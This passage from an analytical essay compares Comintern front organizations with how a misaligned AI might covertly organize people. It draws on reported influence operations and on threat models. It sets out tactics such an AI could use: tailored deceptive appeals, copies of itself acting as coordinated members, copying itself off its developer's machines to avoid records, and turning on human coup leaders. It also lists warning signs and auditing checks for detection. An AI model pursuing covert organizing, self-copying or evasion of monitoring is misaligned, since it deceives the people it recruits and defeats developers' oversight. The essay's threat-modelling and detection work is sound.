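The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and OpenAI usually did not see them producing campaign material with it. They did use it to help make some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, a few of which spread far enough to draw official denials. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) also describes older methods, such as impersonating government officials and tricking schools into holding events that the operators could use as propaganda. OpenAI thought the operation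 closely resembled those "of the pre-AI age".

The case is therefore no evidence that an AI chose a cause, hired the researchers or wanted anything. People in Russia made those decisions, and they could probably have run the center without ChatGPT, though it would have taken more work. OpenAI also had to infer what the staff knew, largely from accounts whose owners were reporting to their bosses. People in that position exaggerate, as Münzenberg did in his reports to Moscow. The claim that the staff didn't know who employed them is still believable, because the operators had no obvious reason to invent it.

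The "Mia Clark" case is more instructive. If the reports are right, people with research skills worked for a director who did not exist. Münzenberg and Katz had to appear on platforms and charm visitors in person. A director who exists only in messages doesn't have to do either, and an AI could play the part as easily as a Russian official could.

NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found that stories planted in established news outlets reached more people than campaigns built on fake social media accounts. The Iranian group placed nearly 100 articles under seven false names, while its batches of AI-written comments attracted few likes or replies. This suggests that an AI's greatest advantage over human organizers, its ability to produce enormous quantities of text, is smaller than it looks.

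None of these experiments and incidents involved an AI that built an organization for its own ends, and no confirmed case seems to be publicly known. This is only moderately comforting, because nobody would have identified a front that was working well. Outsiders took years to learn how Moscow had financed Münzenberg. But if clumsy AI-run fronts were common, some would probably have been discovered.

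### How an AI would differ from the Comintern

An AI could run many fronts at once and write a different appeal for every person it approached. The Comintern had to print one manifesto for both pacifists and revolutionaries, which was awkward and led to quarrels over the wording. But tailored appeals are risky because members talk to each other. A pacifist and a soldier who joined the same group for opposite reasons would find out at the first meeting, and the messages they had received would prove that the AI had told them different things.

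Running many fronts also makes the AI more likely to be caught. Suppose each front has a 5 percent chance of exposure in a given year, independently of the others. With one front, the AI would probably escape notice that year. With ten, the chance that at least one is exposed is 40 percent, and with a hundred it is over 99 percent. If all the fronts share payment accounts or a writing style, investigators could trace the rest from the first. Münzenberg's committees survived repeated exposure because many of their supporters did not mind working with communists. It is unknown whether people would be as relaxed about a hidden AI, though the reaction on Reddit suggests they would not.

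The Comintern also had a state behind it. The Soviet Union covered the losses of Münzenberg's businesses, took in the Bulgarians after the Leipzig trial and offered supporters a country to admire. An AI acting against its developers would have no treasury or embassy, and would need some person or company to open a bank account for it.

A misaligned AI would also have trouble keeping secrets from the company that runs it. The Comintern's files stayed closed for decades, but OpenAI could examine the Russian operators' conversations while their operation was still running. An AI that runs on its developer's computers leaves records there. It might avoid this by copying itself to other machines, though banks, web hosts and email companies would still keep records of what its organizations did. Records help only if somebody looks at them, and a large AI company has far more conversations than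 its staff can read.

The human core of a front would be the hardest part for an AI to replace. Communists in a fraction accepted party discipline because they believed in the party, and some of them went to prison for it. Few people feel that way about an AI, though some are attached to particular models. When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that it brought the model back for paying subscribers within days. These users were defending a product they knew and liked, and there is no good evidence that the model organized them. But their protest shows that people will campaign for an AI openly, without a front.

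An AI might instead form the core out of copies of itself. In an organization that meets online, five invented members could agree on their votes in advance, as five communists did, and have the same advantage over ten undecided colleagues. Copies of one model might be more dependable than the Comintern's own people were, but copies with different instructions and memories could end up pursuing different goals. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests making coordination harder by not letting the copies used across a government share one large memory.

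An AI with stable aims might have an advantage over Moscow, because it would not have to impose changes in the party line. It could leave a front's members alone for years to pursue a cause they sincerely believed in. Its eventual request might be small, such as opposing one clause in a bill.

### Whether it would still need people

The first step of the argument may not stay true for long. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, notes that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. Sufficiently advanced AI would remove this restraint by doing their jobs, so the leaders of a coup would no longer need to win human supporters. The same reasoning applies to an AI acting for itself. If it could run factories, weapons and offices through machines, it would have little need to recruit people through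 front organizations.

Forethought describes AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, deployed in armies and governments. An AI-run front would matter most before that point, when AI can organize people but still needs them. This period might last a long time or hardly exist. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests there could be a gap of several years, because persuading someone takes less foresight than long-term strategy. But running a front takes more foresight than winning an argument, since the organizer has to keep up the deception for years. An AI that can do this may be almost capable enough to do without the front.

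People would still be useful in that period for things only they can legally or credibly do, such as voting, testifying, holding office and owning companies. An AI might find it easier to influence a few people in important positions than to recruit thousands. Forethought mentions one version of this, in which a group stages a coup with AI systems that it wrongly believes are loyal, and those systems later take power from the group. The coup's leaders would then be the unwitting supporters, because they would know about the plot but not that it was the AI systems' plot.

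### Warning signs

Undisclosed funding is the warning sign that applies best to an AI-run organization. Such an organization would have expenses, and a member could ask who pays the rent and the secretary, much as Abraham Cahan did in 1922. Cahan also objected to investigators chosen by the accused, and that objection is stronger when the accused could produce flawless accounts. An auditor would have to trace the money to actual people as well as check the arithmetic. Even then, a hidden donor would not prove deception, since many honest charities have anonymous donors.

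Prepared resolutions are a much weaker sign than they used to be. They gave the organizers at Madison an advantage in 1939, but now anyone can have an AI draft a polished resolution in a minute, and many honest members will. Investigators would do better to look for coordination, such as several members who always vote together, never disagree and have never met anyone in person. A video call or an in-person meeting would have been difficult for "Mia Clark", though the call is the less useful check because video can be faked convincingly.

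The sudden reversals that followed the 1939 pact were revealing because everyone could see Moscow's new line. A misaligned AI would not publish a line, so a single reversal would be hard to interpret. It would be more telling if unrelated organizations, such as a tenants' union, a veterans' charity and a wildlife trust, all adopted the same position on AI regulation in the same month. Even this could be innocent if all three used the same popular chatbot to draft their statements and a software update had changed its answers on the subject.

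In that case, outsiders could test the chatbot directly. Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could ask it the same questions every week and look for changes. This works for a public chatbot. It would not catch an AI that behaves normally in public and organizes through private email, so an organization's members would have to watch for that themselves. They could ask who can dismiss the secretary and whether anyone ever has.
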